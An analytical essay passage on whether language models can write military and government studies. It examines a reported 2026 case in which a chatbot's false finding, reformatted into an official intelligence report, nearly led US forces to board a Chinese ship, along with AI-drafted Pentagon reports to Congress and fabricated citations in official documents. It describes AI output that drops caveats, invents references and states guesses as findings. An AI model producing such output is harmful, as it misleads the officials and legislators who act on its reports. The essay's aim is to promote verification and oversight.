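Models can most clearly produce studies for which staff supply the text and a reader can check the result against it. Copilot, using a model from 2023, could already turn a drone transcript into an incident report. Surveys of published research look feasible too, given how much the NeurIPS authors liked the agents' reviews. However, those reviews were incomplete, as the two agents' papers cited 16 and 36 works, while the original papers cited 52 and 69.

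Operations research calculations also suit an agent that can run hundreds of experiments. It could repeat the port calculation for every plausible kill probability, and would find that the average number of hits rises above the limit of four once the probability falls below about 0.68. The study assumed 0.7, so the plan only narrowly meets the limit. A trial of 20 shots can't distinguish 0.68 from 0.70, and a commander would probably want to know that before accepting three batteries. A tired analyst might skip these repeat calculations, and a colleague could check them in an afternoon.

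Routine intelligence reports with a fixed format are another candidate, since an agency could issue some of them without a human drafter. For example, software could count the ships in a satellite image of a harbour and fill in the date, the number and the change since yesterday. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, would be a natural place for such a product. It wouldn't need a language model, because an image-recognition system can count the ships and a few lines of ordinary code can fill in the template. An agency's statement that no human wrote a report is therefore little evidence about whether language models can do research, unless the agency also says what did write it and whether anyone reviewed it before release.

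When software counts the ships in an image, a person with access to the image can check the count. It is much harder to check the software's explanation of why the ships are there. In the false report on a Chinese ship, the analyst used AI partly for such interpretation. The CIA's assessments of what foreign leaders plan to do consist largely of interpretation of this kind.

Language models can write staff-college papers, but this creates a problem for the colleges. *A Modern Frankenstein*, an article in the Canadian Army Journal, argues that ChatGPT lets officers generate good academic text without effort and without developing their critical abilities. Colleges set these papers mainly to train officers, so better models make the problem worse.

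A two-year study of which aircraft to buy looks out of reach for now, as does a strategic estimate based on secret sources that contradict each other. The aircraft study requires a team to decide what the aircraft is for, notice when a line of work has failed, and sometimes discard months of results. The agents in the shadow evaluations were worst at these judgements, even though they were doing AI research, where they could run real experiments to test their ideas. A model could write a convincing draft of either study, which might be useful as something to argue with, but there is no good public evidence that its conclusions would be sound enough to act on.

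Defence ministries are well placed to test how well a model can write a complete study, because they keep finished studies that have never been on the web. They could give an agent on a classified network the question and sources that the original team had, then ask a separate team to grade both versions without knowing which was which. This would reduce the bias that Kirgis and colleagues had to accept. The graders would still be judging the reasoning, and could themselves be wrong about the adversary. With old cases in which the truth later came out, they could check the conclusions against what happened. But a model may have read how those cases ended, so the ministry would have to use cases whose outcome is still secret or more recent than the model's training data.

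## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

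Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives a full summary of CNN's account. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reports on the ship's cargo manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. Officials found the error when they looked at the report more closely, shortly before the operation was due to begin.

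### How well the story is supported

All of CNN's sources are anonymous, and some parts of the story have more sources than others. The table combines Israel National News' summary with the CNN passage included in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

| Claim | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four people |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
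| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other person |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One person |
| Similar hallucinations have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One person |

Four people's word is decent evidence of the interception, though they may all have learned of it from the same internal account. Neither Israel National News nor Slashdot says how many sources described what the analyst asked or how the chatbot answered, the details that matter most for judging the model. CNN couldn't identify the chatbot or establish what the ship was carrying. The ship's name and the exact date aren't public, as Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out, so outsiders can't look for the ship in commercial tracking data.

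Other outlets changed details when they retold the story. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* described the planned boarding as an attack. The Indian Express attributed the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different people, although CNN attributed both to one person.

The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN before publication, but an official replied to other outlets the same day. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reported that the official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) carried the same reply in Spanish and noted that Beijing had said nothing. The reply neither confirms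 nor denies the story, and it is not evidence either way because the official cited a general policy of not commenting.

Within two days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments. Their letter doesn't independently confirm the episode, since the extracts in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* refer to "a public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination". The senators also wrote that Special Operations Command Pacific had disseminated the false intelligence, whereas CNN's account links the command only to the original reports on the manifest.

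An official investigation could settle most of this. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American fighter for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the investigation the Navy later published, which traced the series of problems behind the mistake. No such investigation of the Chinese ship episode seems to be public, so any analysis has to assume CNN's account is broadly right.

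### Who gave the chatbot the secret material

The Indian Express reported that the analyst gave the chatbot a mix of signals intelligence and open-source information. Hindustan Times reported that the chatbot "fused together" open sources and secret intelligence "in government holdings", which suggests the tool had access to secret files. Several other outlets use similar wording, so this version is probably closer to CNN's. But "in government holdings" only means that the government held the intelligence, and doesn't explain how the chatbot got it.

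Both versions are technically possible. The Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 to use eight AI companies' technology in classified systems (Warren, 2026), and players in the War College's classified wargame had already used Donovan in May 2025. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the Pentagon had promoted GenAI.mil for research and for formatting documents, the two things the analyst used AI for, but nobody has shown that the analyst used it. An internal tool might have been no more accurate than a public one, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal ones are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

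An analyst who pasted in the intercepts could tell an investigator which ones they were, though pasting them into a public chatbot would have been a serious breach of secrecy. If the tool searched secret files by itself, the analyst may never have opened the intercepts behind the conclusion. But a tool of that kind can log every passage it retrieves, so an investigator might have a better record of the evidence than if the analyst had pasted it in.

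### From the manifest to the boarding party

Nobody has said what the cargo was, so suppose the manifest listed 40 vacuum pumps. Food factories and uranium enrichment plants both use them.

The analyst started from reports about the manifest. The shipper who writes a manifest may describe the goods vaguely or falsely, and a report about the manifest may leave out an important detail. Checking the reports would have required the original entry, preferably with the pumps' manufacturer and model number.

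"What are these pumps most likely for?" is a better question than "Could these pumps be used in a nuclear weapons programme?", because the answer to the second is yes for a great deal of innocent cargo. A reviewer who sees only the answer can't tell which question the analyst asked, so the prompt has to stay with the answer.

The chatbot then combined its sources. Suppose it found a web page about pumps in enrichment plants and an intercepted message about "the equipment" arriving on Thursday. The claim that this ship is carrying nuclear components appears in neither source. A reviewer would need to see both passages side by side and get help from an engineer who knows which pumps an enrichment plant can use. Secrecy makes this harder, because the engineer may not be cleared to read the intercept, and a commander who is cleared may lack the engineer's knowledge of pumps.

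Copies of a circulated report can look like separate confirmations, as can web pages that repeat the same claim. To prevent this, any headquarters that repeats the finding in its daily summary would have to cite the original report. The sender would also need a list of everyone who received the report to be able to withdraw it later.

The officers planning to board needed evidence that didn't come from the chatbot, because nuclear weapons components are extremely rare cargo. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries them, and the chatbot flags 95% of those ships but also 1% of the others. For every 10,000 ships, it would flag about 100 that weren't carrying components and, most likely, the one that was. A flag would therefore be correct only about 1% of the time. If a second check with the same error rates also flagged the ship, the probability would rise to about 47%, but only if the two checks'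 errors were independent, and they wouldn't be if the officers asked the same chatbot again. The odds for this ship were probably better than one in 10,000, since somebody had a reason to look at its manifest, but one unconfirmed finding was still weak grounds for an armed boarding.

A check by the analyst might have taken minutes. By the time somebody did make one, there were aircraft in the air.

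### How a standard format hides where a claim came from

The second use of AI may have done more than the first to get the error through, although it only put an existing finding into the usual layout. The Slovenian news site 24ur describes the result as the type of report that military officials trust. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a laundering of authority. Someone reading an answer in a chat window knows that a chatbot wrote it, but the next person receives an official document from an analyst and has no such reason to be suspicious.

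Suppose the chatbot's first answer was "These pumps could be suitable for enriching uranium, and an intercepted message may refer to the same delivery." A model asked for a standard report might turn this into "Signals intelligence and open sources indicate that the vessel is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme." The new sentence is shorter and sounds more professional, but several things have gone missing:

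- "Could" and "may" have disappeared, so a possibility now reads as a finding.
- The two sources seem to support the same claim. In fact one is about pumps in general and the other is about a delivery.
- The reader can't tell that a chatbot connected them.

Each change looks like ordinary editing. If the first answer had already stated the conclusion flatly, the second step could have rewritten it without adding any hallucination. A reviewer who compared the report with the chatbot's answer would then have found nothing wrong, and could have caught the mistake only by checking the manifest and the intercepts.

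People lose track of where information came from in the same way when they summarise each other's work. Standard formats are still useful to armed forces because they let a commander find the main judgement quickly and compare reports from different units. They also used to offer some protection, because an analyst who had to fill in the section on sources would normally go back to them, but a model can fill it in without doing so.

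A format could instead require the name of the model, the prompt, the passage behind each important claim, and the name of the person who opened that passage. A general label saying "produced with AI assistance" would help as little as the warning that covered all of Biswas's paper. It isn't publicly known whether the real report carried any label. CNN reported that officials discovered the use of AI only when they investigated further, which suggests that the report had no label or that nobody had noticed it.

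### The check that stopped the operation

The accounts differ on what the officials noticed. In the passage Slashdot quotes, they found that AI had helped generate the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Engadget mentions only the discovery that the report was AI-generated. According to Perfil, officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in how the cargo was identified. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts".

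If the officials stopped because they learned that a chatbot was involved, a clear label could have stopped the report much earlier. If they stopped because the cargo data didn't fit, the catch depended on somebody being able to get at the originals and understand them. The reason they looked is also unknown. If it was a review that staff carry out before every boarding, the same review would probably catch the next false report too, though perhaps just as late. If they looked because one officer happened to have doubts, the next report might get through.

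Chip.pl observes that there was a human in the loop throughout. A person asked the question, a person sent the report, and other people prepared the operation, so a rule requiring human involvement at every stage would have changed nothing. People caught the error by comparing the claim with the evidence for it.

### Whether AI caused the near miss

If CNN's sources are right, the chatbot's false identification was one cause of the incident, but people also had to act on it. The analyst sent it out, and the people who planned the operation accepted it until almost the last moment. A proper check before circulation would have kept the error from having serious consequences.

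It is harder to say what would have happened without the chatbot. The analyst might have recognised the cargo, asked a specialist, or made the same mistake unaided. It would help to know how the reports from Hawaii described the cargo. If they already described it as suspicious, the chatbot may only have strengthened that suspicion, but the case against the chatbot is much stronger if they described ordinary goods. Investigators could also give the same model the same question and documents several times to see how often it repeats the error.

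AI may also have weakened the checks. Some officials told CNN that the technology puts analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster, and several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. Both claims are plausible and fit what is known about automation bias, but they are anonymous opinions about analysts in general. No public information shows how old this analyst was or how much time they had. The Pentagon's push for rapid adoption and the lack of common standards for verifying AI output may also have contributed. The danger was already known. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, had compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" in a Fortune article (2024).

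The senators' letter also describes a US strike in February 2026 that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed nearly 200 children and adults, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The senators cite public reports of an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data. But CNN had earlier reported that US commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If so, AI was not solely to blame, and better software might not have prevented the strike. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

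"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement. An armed boarding could have gone badly, especially with a war under way nearby, but it would have led to a clash only if the crew or the Chinese navy had resisted, and to a war only if both governments had escalated. Perfil rightly says there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether a confrontation would have followed.

A close precedent dates from 1993, long before chatbots, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships shadowed the ship for weeks. Saudi officials then inspected it in the port of Dammam, with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals. The dispute damaged relations but led to no fighting, perhaps because China agreed to the inspection.

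### Iraq's weapons in 2002

A much larger failure of human analysis came in October 2002, when the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. All three claims were wrong. The nuclear claim rested partly on a mistake about what a piece of cargo was for, as in the case of the Chinese ship. The CIA believed that a shipment of aluminium tubes was for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for something else, and they turned out to be for artillery rockets.

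The Iraq estimate also lost its caveats. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee described a "layering" effect, in which analysts based judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. The claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled, but it looked far better supported by the time it reached policymakers.

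The Iraq estimate took about three weeks to write, and the invasion came more than five months later. Nobody has published a timetable for the ship report, but a chatbot can answer a question and format a report in minutes, and the operation was nearly under way before anyone checked the intelligence properly. Extra time doesn't guarantee a better check. There was enough time before the invasion to question the evidence on Iraq, and UN inspectors there were finding no weapons.

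Many analysts from several agencies worked on the Iraq estimate, whereas CNN's account of the ship report mentions only one. Having more analysts didn't prevent the error, but it did put disagreement on record. The estimate included the Energy Department's doubts about the tubes and a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, so a careful reader could see that the experts were divided. An analyst working alone with a chatbot produces no dissent unless somebody asks for it. But whole agencies had staked their reputations on the Iraq estimate, which made it hard to abandon, while officials were able to drop one analyst's report in time to stop an operation.

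Investigators eventually traced the laboratory claim to Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. A chatbot's explanation of why it misread a manifest couldn't serve the same purpose as his admission, because it would be more generated text. But if the tool kept a log, an inspector general could read the exact question, the passages it retrieved and the answer it gave, a fuller record than an analyst's memory of 2002 can provide. If the analyst used a public chatbot and deleted the conversation, the finished report may be the only record.

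## The Pentagon's AI-drafted reports to Congress

Between April and June 2026, two Pentagon officials said publicly that staff could draft reports to Congress with AI, and both were pleased with the results. Members of Congress usually have only the report itself, whereas the officials who found the error in the ship report could go back to the intelligence behind it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the better-known claim on 12 June at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. In the transcript published with Hudson's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), he lists uses of GenAI.mil and says that someone who owes Congress an annual report can "load all the papers onto it" and get a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

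### One example and one compliment

Michael didn't name a report or say how anyone had measured the hours. Just before this, he described staff delighted that AI can write a job description, then switched to the first person. He may have meant a report his own office owes, or he may have been imitating a typical user. A week later Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, wrote that, according to Michael, AI had cut the time for these reports "exponentially", which is a broad claim to base on one example.

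The five hours are also hard to interpret. A model can write a long document in minutes, so people presumably spend most of that time finding the papers, uploading them and correcting the draft, which may already include some checking. But Michael called only the 200 hours "staffing time", so the five hours may be elapsed time. If four people worked throughout those five hours, the correct comparison would be between 200 hours of staff time and 20.

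Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary for science and technology, had told a similar story on 23 April at a conference named after Box, a document storage company. Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* repeats it from DefenseScoop's coverage. Glassman told a short-staffed team that owed Congress a report to use GenAI.mil and do the best it could. A week later the team told him that this was "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman didn't identify the report, so outsiders can't compare it with earlier ones, and the praise came from the team that wrote it. The time saved is also unclear, since five people working full-time for a week put in 200 hours.

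TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* attributes Glassman's instruction to Michael, which makes two separate anecdotes look like one official's policy.

### What Congress asks for

Congress decides what the Pentagon may spend but relies on it for most of the information about how the money is spent, so it writes reporting requirements into the annual defence authorization act, the appropriations acts and the committee reports that accompany them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) mentions requirements on subjects as different as risk management in acquisitions and air and missile defence on Guam.

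Pentagon figures in GAO's review show 513 new reporting requirements from Congress in fiscal year 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal year 2020. Ars Technica described this as a rise in the number of reports, but a requirement can be for a briefing instead. Some requirements also recur, while others apply only if a particular event happens. Congress clearly asks for far more than it used to, but the figures don't show how many reports the Pentagon sends.

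A wrong report can lead Congress to spend money badly. Suppose a committee asks how many air-defence batteries a port needs, the Pentagon answers that three would protect it adequately, and the committee pays for three. If the Pentagon underestimated the size of the adversary's salvo, the members learn this during an attack or when a later report corrects the error.

An empty report is harder to notice than an inaccurate one. "The department continues to assess options for strengthening the port's defences" would pass any accuracy check, but it doesn't give the number the committee wanted somebody to work out. A reporting requirement can make officials investigate something they would otherwise have left alone, but a model can produce the report from papers already on file without anyone investigating.

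Suppose Congress asks whether a radar site will open on time. The latest document on file is a schedule from March that says it will, but the concrete cracked in May. A model working from the file will report that the site is on schedule. Somebody has to phone the site to learn about the concrete.

Michael said that the department launched Gemini on its unclassified networks, so staff also can't load secret papers there. If the only good estimate of the salvo is classified, the model will write the report without it.

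### What the 200 hours contained

Much of the work on a report happens before and after the writing, according to GAO. The Pentagon's Legislative Affairs office reads the acts and committee reports, identifies the reporting requirements and assigns each one to part of the department. This takes three to six months. The parts often disagree about which of them should prepare a report. One told GAO that it typically contests 25% to 50% of the requirements it receives, though another said that more than 90% of assignments were correct. The responsible office prepares the report, and others then review and sign it.

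That review can settle what the department thinks. On the port, the Army might want to keep its batteries somewhere else, the Navy might plan to move its ships out before an attack, and the budget office might know there is no money for a fourth battery. If those offices have argued for two weeks and agreed on three, the sentence "three batteries would be adequate" records their decision, but a model can write the same sentence before anyone has agreed.

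An office that reads the draft carefully will object, and the argument will take as long as it did before. If nobody objects, Congress may receive a position that the department never took, and the Army and the Navy may later contradict it at a hearing.

Michael didn't say whether his 200 hours included this work. If they covered only gathering papers and writing, the saving is more believable, and the later review still happens. If they included the consultation, that part of the job still has to be done after the five-hour draft.

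GAO also found that the department had little data on how long the steps take and recommended collecting it. The department agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. An individual office may have timed its own work, but nothing indicates that the 200-hour figure comes from a department-wide measurement.

Many of the department's reports to Congress include an estimate of what they cost to produce, with labour listed separately. These estimates are rough, but they offer an easy way to check claimed savings in staff time. If staff time on an annual report fell from 200 hours to five, the labour figure in the next edition should fall by more than 95%.

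Faster drafting won't make reports arrive much sooner. For one person, 200 hours is five weeks of work, but assigning the report can take six months. Reviewing a finished draft can also be slow. The Pentagon usually gets 30 days to comment on GAO's own drafts, and GAO (2025) reported that late comments had delayed some of its reports to Congress.

A model might help more at the start, when officials search the statutes for reporting requirements. Elizabeth Field, who led GAO's 2022 review, has said that they go through the text "almost line by line". A model could list each requirement it finds with its section number, and an official could check the entries against the statutes. It might miss some, but the offices that will have to write the reports already do their own searches and would probably notice the omissions.

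### How long it takes to check a draft

Suppose a report cites 30 sources and a staff member takes ten minutes to open each one and confirm that it supports the report. The checking would take five hours, which is all the time Michael gave for the draft.

Ten minutes per source is optimistic, because one source may support several claims. A 30-page report with five factual claims on each page has 150 claims, which would take 25 hours to check at ten minutes each. Added to Michael's five, that makes 30 hours, still 85% less than 200. At this rate, staff could check 1,170 claims before using up the 195 hours saved. If Michael's figures are right, staff have time to check reports thoroughly, but his claim doesn't establish whether anyone does.

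Checking a sample would be quicker. If 15 of the 150 claims are wrong, checking 30 at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one error, which should be enough to send the draft back. If only two are wrong, a sample of 30 will miss both about 64% of the time. So even when a draft is generally sound, the office still has to check the most important claims, such as the size of the salvo, every time.

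None of these checks would find the cracked concrete, because the March schedule really does say that the site will open on time.

When the interviewer at Hudson asked about hallucinations, Michael mentioned the department's written policies and one-hour training. He said the same rules apply to web browsers, which people can also use in forbidden ways. But a model can hallucinate even when its user follows every rule, so a list of forbidden uses won't prevent it.

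Later in the interview, Michael said that the department uses AI for "human drudgery" and leaves things that require judgement to people. A report to Congress often involves both, such as copying the number of interceptors delivered last year into a table and deciding whether three batteries are adequate. If staff load all the papers into a model and ask for a complete draft, the model writes both parts.

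Ars Technica says it is unclear how the Pentagon reviews AI-drafted reports for accuracy. GAO describes a process of review and signatures for reports in general, but doesn't say whether the reviewers open the sources. Neither Michael nor Glassman gave an error rate. The Pentagon would also need to repeat any check when the model changes. An office that had tested Gemini's drafts in June would know little about drafts from ChatGPT and Grok, which joined the platform later.

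### The case for letting a model draft

Officials have good reasons to want help with these reports, since many are repetitive and some probably get very few readers. The department was already frustrated with them in 2019, when its Legislative Affairs office produced a document called *A Report on Reports*. A recurring report with a fixed structure is a sensible job for a model, because staff can compare the draft with last year's edition and concentrate on what changed. They also need to check that the sentences carried over are still true.

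Glassman's team was short-staffed, and without AI it might have produced a late or hurried report. A report that arrives after Congress has voted on the money is of little use. In a review of 11 federal agencies, GAO (2025) lists better writing among the possible benefits of generative AI. However, DefenseScoop's opinion article *Improved but incomplete* says that GenAI.mil often needs clunky workarounds that slow people down.

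The total saving would be smaller than the headline figure suggests. If each of the 1,429 requirements from 2020 took 200 hours, and AI cut each to five hours, the department would save about 279,000 hours a year, the working time of about 139 people in a department of roughly 3.5 million. This is a rough estimate, because some reports take much more than 200 hours and others much less. Spending 25 hours checking each report would take the time of about 18 people. The department has asked for a budget of $1.5 trillion, and one wrong report about a large programme could easily cost more than all the drafting time saved is worth.

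If nobody reads a report, Congress should stop asking for it. Having a model write the report saves the department some time, but it also makes the requirement less annoying and so less likely to end. Members might even ask for more reports if they believe each one takes only five hours.

### What Congress would need to know

In the same interview, Michael argued that Congress, not an AI company, should make the rules that protect Americans from military uses of AI. To make those rules, members need accurate information about what the military is doing, and much of it comes from the Pentagon, so his argument is also a strong reason to care about the quality of these reports.

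GenAI.mil is open to the whole workforce, so nearly every report could soon carry a label disclosing that AI helped to write it. A committee would learn more from a list of the documents that staff loaded. Members who saw the March schedule on the list could ask whether there was anything newer. The department could put secret titles in a classified annex.

Members can also ask in person. In the weeks after Glassman's remark, Michael addressed a House subcommittee on 14 May (Michael, 2026, *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*) and appeared before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee five days later (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). A senator could ask which reports a model had drafted and who had opened the sources. An official who has to answer follow-up questions needs to understand the report, even if a model wrote it.

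GAO could test the reports more thoroughly, because it has a legal right to agencies' records. It could take 20 AI-drafted reports and 20 written by people, check a random sample of claims in each, and publish the error rate for each group. People make mistakes too, so Michael's claim would be much more credible if the AI drafts had no more errors than the others. GAO would also have to check whether each report answered Congress's question, because a report could avoid errors by saying very little.

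The Pentagon has few people of its own working on AI standards. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. The finding isn't directly about reports to Congress, but three people can't inspect many such reports.

Outsiders can help check a report when it is public. According to Ars Technica, the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report about AI in business after a research group, GPTZero, found false claims in its case studies. In December 2022 Congress passed a law to put many of the reports it requires on a public website, with exceptions such as classified information. A university or newspaper could check those published there.

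### When Congress also reads with a model

In September 2025 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, announced that the House would start using Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Committee staff with many Pentagon reports to read will be tempted to ask it for a summary of each.

Suppose a Pentagon analyst writes in one page of notes that three batteries will probably protect the port, but that there is a 29% chance they won't. A model turns the notes into 40 pages and puts the 29% on page 31. The committee's model then reduces the 40 pages to five lines, starting with a statement that three batteries are adequate. If a warning has an 80% chance of surviving the drafting and a 50% chance of then surviving the summary (both numbers are invented), it reaches the committee only 40% of the time, so the members would have been better served by the original page of notes.

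Drafting with a language model also makes it easier to hide bad news. An office that wanted to hide the 29% figure used to have to write the other 39 pages itself. Now it can ask a model for more background and obscure the figure without including a false sentence.

At two hours each, reading 1,429 reports would take about 2,900 hours, which two full-time employees could do in less than a year. Finding people who know enough to spot problems in reports on subjects as different as air defence and military housing is much harder. A model would be most useful to those people, because it could do their routine searching.

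A model could list the questions the law requires the Pentagon to answer and point to the passage, if any, that answers each one. It could also compare this year's report with last year's and show which numbers have changed. The staff can check both by reading the relevant pages. They should be more careful about asking a model whether the evidence supports the conclusion, because RAND's systems did badly on a simpler version of that task.

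If the law required the Pentagon to report on the second week of attacks and the report covers only the first salvo, a model may find the gap in seconds, but the committee's members still have to act on it, for example by withholding money until the Pentagon answers.

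## Fabricated references and whether reviewers catch them

The easiest thing to check in an AI-drafted report is whether the sources in its footnotes exist. At least four official documents published in 2025 and 2026 cited sources that did not. All four are civilian, although one covers foreign state hackers and reads much like an intelligence assessment. In each case, people outside the organisation found the errors after publication.

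| Document | Who found the errors | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA threat reports (EU), October and November 2025 | Researchers at a German university | ENISA admitted errors and edited the references |
| Draft national AI policy (South Africa), April 2026 | The news site News24 | The minister withdrew the draft |
| Children's health report (US), May 2025 | Journalists | The White House issued a corrected version within hours |
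| Deloitte study for the Australian government, 2025 | Academics, through a newspaper | Deloitte corrected the study and refunded part of the fee |

### Four documents with false references

Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule thought some passages in reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sounded odd, so they checked the links and found that many didn't work. "All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* cites Der Spiegel's count of 26 wrong footnotes out of 492 in one report, about 5%. Links also break when a website moves its pages, but the wording of some of these addresses suggested that a language model had written them. For example, a link to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard.

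ENISA took responsibility and said it had let AI make "minor editorial revisions". If so, some of the 26 may have been correct links to real pages until the model rewrote them. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) says the ENISA, South African and American documents were all "built partly on research that did not exist". That may be too harsh on ENISA, because a wrong address for a real page is less serious than an invented study. But a reader who finds a dead link can't tell which of the two it is.

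The annual report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), thanks several networks of national officials and industry bodies for "valuable feedback and validation". Either none of them reported the bad links, or they read the text before the AI revised it. If they read it before the revision, their review couldn't have caught errors introduced afterwards. The current version's change log has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and both consist only of the words "References edited". Anyone who relied on the October version would have to compare the footnotes one by one to find out what changed.

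News24 found that at least six of the 67 academic sources in South Africa's draft AI policy didn't exist. Accounts differ on whether the journals were real. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* reports that they were, and that editors of several confirmed the articles were fake. The news site iAfrica quotes News24 as calling several journals "completely fictitious". ABP Live names three journals whose editors replied, so its account is better supported, at least for those three. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft in late April 2026 and promised consequences for those who had drafted and checked it. He called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation", which suggests that he hadn't yet established how the fake sources got into the draft.

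The American document was the Make America Healthy Again report on children's health. NOTUS, a news site in Washington, first reported that some of the studies it cited didn't exist. The Washington Post found that dozens of footnotes carried a marker associated with OpenAI's citations. The marker suggests somebody used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that a particular reference is false, since ChatGPT can also cite real pages. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues".

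In August 2025 the Australian Financial Review reported academics' allegations that a study Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations contained fake references and invented quotations. Deloitte confirmed the next month that generative AI had caused errors in the citations. According to iAfrica, a 526-page Deloitte report on healthcare for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had the same fault, and Canada has since changed its disclosure rules for contractors.

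Three of the four organisations corrected the references and kept the document. That may be enough if only the link was wrong. If the source never existed, somebody also has to ask where the claim came from. Suppose a draft of the port study cites an invented paper for the salvo of 40 missiles, and an editor replaces it with a real paper that gives a figure of about 40. The link now works, but the editor has chosen the evidence to fit the number, and later readers won't see the broken reference, which was the only sign that something was wrong.

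The nearest known military case is the report on the Chinese ship, in which a chatbot produced a false finding but, as far as anyone has said, no false reference. George writes that there is no public case of AI-generated citations undermining a nuclear assessment.

### How common false references are

The best recent figures come from academic publishing, where anyone can look up the references. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University examined papers indexed in PubMed, a database of medical research. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 cited a paper that didn't exist, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate was one in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025, so it has risen about tenfold since 2023. The team used AI to separate fabrications from untidy formatting, so its count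 depends partly on a model's judgement.

Other counts are higher. Nature's *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* (2026) reports one analysis in which 2.6% of papers from 2025 had at least one suspect citation, up from about 0.3% a year earlier. Another found 2% to 6% at four computer-science conferences, but it counted references with rephrased titles, while Topaz's team tried to exclude formatting problems.

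Nature's journalists also worked with Grounded AI, a British company, to check more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. The Slop News' *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don't exist* reports that 65 of them, or about 1.6%, had at least one invalid reference. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million publications from 2025 would be affected. Because the sample contains only 65 cases, the range from chance alone is roughly 85,000 to 140,000. The estimate also assumes that invalid references are as common at other publishers as at these five.

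These rates are shares of papers, whereas ENISA's 5% is a share of footnotes. If a typical paper has 40 references and an affected paper has one fake, one paper in 277 is about one reference in 11,000. ENISA's report had one wrong footnote in 19. The comparison is unfair to ENISA, because its total may include wrong web addresses for real pages and nobody would have written about the report if its footnotes had been fine. Still, an average rate for published papers is a poor guide to the error rate in a document whose references a model has edited and nobody has checked.

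Published papers also show only the fabricated references that authors, editors and reviewers missed. Models produce many more. In a 2023 study that George cites, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. In a 2025 experiment published in JMIR Mental Health, GPT-4o fabricated about one reference in five, and nearly two-thirds of its references were either fabricated or inaccurate. All three models are now out of date. Newer models that search for sources before they write should fabricate fewer references, and George calls this the design choice most associated with lower fabrication.

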